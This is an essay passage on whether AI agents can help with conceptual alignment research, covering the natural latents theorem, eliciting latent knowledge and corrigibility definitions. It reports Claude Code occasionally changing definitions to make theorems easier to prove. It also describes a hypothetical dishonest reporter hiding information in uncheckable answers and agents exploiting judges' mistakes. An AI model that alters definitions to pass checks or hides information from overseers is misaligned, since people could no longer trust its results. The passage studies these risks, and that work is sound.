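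The theorem compares the errors of deterministic and stochastic latents, meaning how far each falls short of the ideal conditions. Lorell proved that the best deterministic latent's error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. The failed proof would have given a factor of 9. Readers, many of them using AI, soon reduced the factor to 698, then 517, then 96, and finally below 7. Another calculation showed that it can't be as low as 2.

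One reader had already formalized the conjecture by hand. After someone linked Lorell's proof to that version, the reader checked the proof with Comparator and no longer had to trust any AI-written definitions.

Claude Opus 5 also helped choose the theorem's statement. The theorem adds several kinds of error together, and one reader wanted a neater version that kept one of them fixed. Claude used a coin toss and an unreliable copy of the result to show that this version was false. A stochastic latent can keep its error small by revealing the toss only 1% of the time, but a deterministic one must reveal it always or never. Never revealing it violates the requirement on the fixed error, and always revealing it makes the other error 100 times as big. At 0.1%, the ratio would be 1,000, so no constant factor can bound the increase.

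Claude explained what had gone wrong and suggested a different theorem that avoids the problem. The reader agreed that the neater version was false, but preferred a weaker version of it that they were already working on. Claude's contribution was much closer to conceptual work than filling in a lemma is, though Claude was improving a statement about a concept that people had invented.

Another case shows how easily people can miss a wrong concept. A reader used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observed quantities, then inspected and approved the formal definitions. When someone asked about the details, the reader noticed that the proof covered only "weak" natural latents, not the "strong" kind they had intended. They soon extended it to cover both.

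These are individual cases, and they come from people who wanted the models to succeed. In 2022, the research organization Ought proposed testing models more systematically by asking them for new ideas about the diamond problem and for criticisms of those ideas. One sample idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped another model predict the predictor's internal activity. A sample criticism was that a dishonest reporter could hide information about that activity in its answers to questions nobody could check, such as whether the dark side of the moon is warmer than usual. Ought supplied both to show what a good model would write, so they aren't evidence of how well models do.

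### Can more work produce the missing definitions?

Ought described the basic disagreement over whether AI can help with enough of alignment research to make a real difference. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano thought it could help substantially. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thought that any AI capable of doing the work would already be dangerous. His objection is a reason not to rely on such an AI, but it doesn't suggest that the AI couldn't find definitions for the disputed terms.

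Past research provides part of the case for having agents try these problems. A researcher at ARC writes that progress on concrete problems made the big picture clearer, which led to more technical progress. Wentworth and Lorell replaced their definition after seeing what was wrong with the theorems that followed from it. Both cases fit Lakatos's account, in which concepts develop out of failed attempts, and agents can make many such attempts.

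Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, argues in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that models can now make real progress in theory. Its founders aren't confident that automation will work in time. They think choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. But they expect theory and experiments to reveal different mistakes. Experiments might show that a definition with elegant theorems doesn't describe any real model, while theory might show that one that fits the experiments is inconsistent.

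The builder-and-breaker game looks especially suitable for agents, because one good counterexample is enough to reject a proposal and people can often understand the counterexample quickly. The tampering example takes a few sentences to explain, but it rules out a family of training methods.

The main argument against agents doing this research is that they need a target, and they may choose whichever definition is easiest to satisfy. Suppose we ask an agent to define corrigibility and prove that some system has it. The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" lists five requirements. A system that does nothing until someone presses its shutdown button, and then shuts down, meets the first four. It fails only the fifth, which was included so that the system would also be useful. Without that requirement, the agent could have submitted a correct proof about a useless system.

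In *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a grant proposal on the funding site Manifund, a mathematician reports seeing Claude Code occasionally change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. The mathematician therefore plans to write the definitions by hand and leave most of the proofs to AI. The mathematician also concedes that theoretical AI safety is currently held back more by a lack of good definitions and conjectures than by a lack of proofs.

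Having agents criticize each other would help, but someone still has to judge the criticism. Christiano and colleagues say they rarely need to make a proposal or a counterexample fully precise to feel that they know which side is winning. They could be wrong about that, and a model trained to win the game might learn to exploit their mistakes.

More work seems to help only if people can recognize a failure. Eliciting latent knowledge is therefore less limited by unclear concepts than it looks. Everyone agrees that a reporter has failed if it reports that the diamond is real despite having information that it is fake, so agents can usefully search for cases where a method would allow this. Corrigibility is harder because researchers disagree about whether an agent that asks people to switch it off has failed, and agents could produce thousands of such cases without settling what "corrigibility"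 should mean.

### Clearing up confusion

The number of formal definitions may also be the wrong measure of progress. adamShimi argued in 2021 that the goal of conceptual research is "deconfusion, not formalization", and that mathematical models are tools for getting clearer about an informal idea. He warned that a formal model can look so much more serious than the intuition behind it that people forget the intuition is what they care about.

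Rob Bensinger described MIRI's early work in similar terms. Its researchers tried to sketch how to align a very capable AI and immediately ran into basic puzzles, such as how a system should reason about itself. They didn't expect the answers to be a design for a safe AI. Bensinger compared them to someone who isn't sure whether a computer could play chess even in principle. Resolving that question wouldn't produce a good chess program, but anyone still confused about it is unlikely to design one.

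Conceptual progress is difficult to reward. A company can count how many definitions compile or how many theorems an agent proves, but it can't easily measure whether its researchers are less confused. It could ask them whether an explanation helped, but they might also give a good score to a persuasive explanation of a bad idea.

The distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator is an example of what agents would need to produce. Christiano and colleagues described it using simplified diagrams and an imaginary diamond. It doesn't solve the problem, but anyone who understands it can see why a million more labelled videos won't help. No agent seems to have produced a comparable distinction in alignment research yet.
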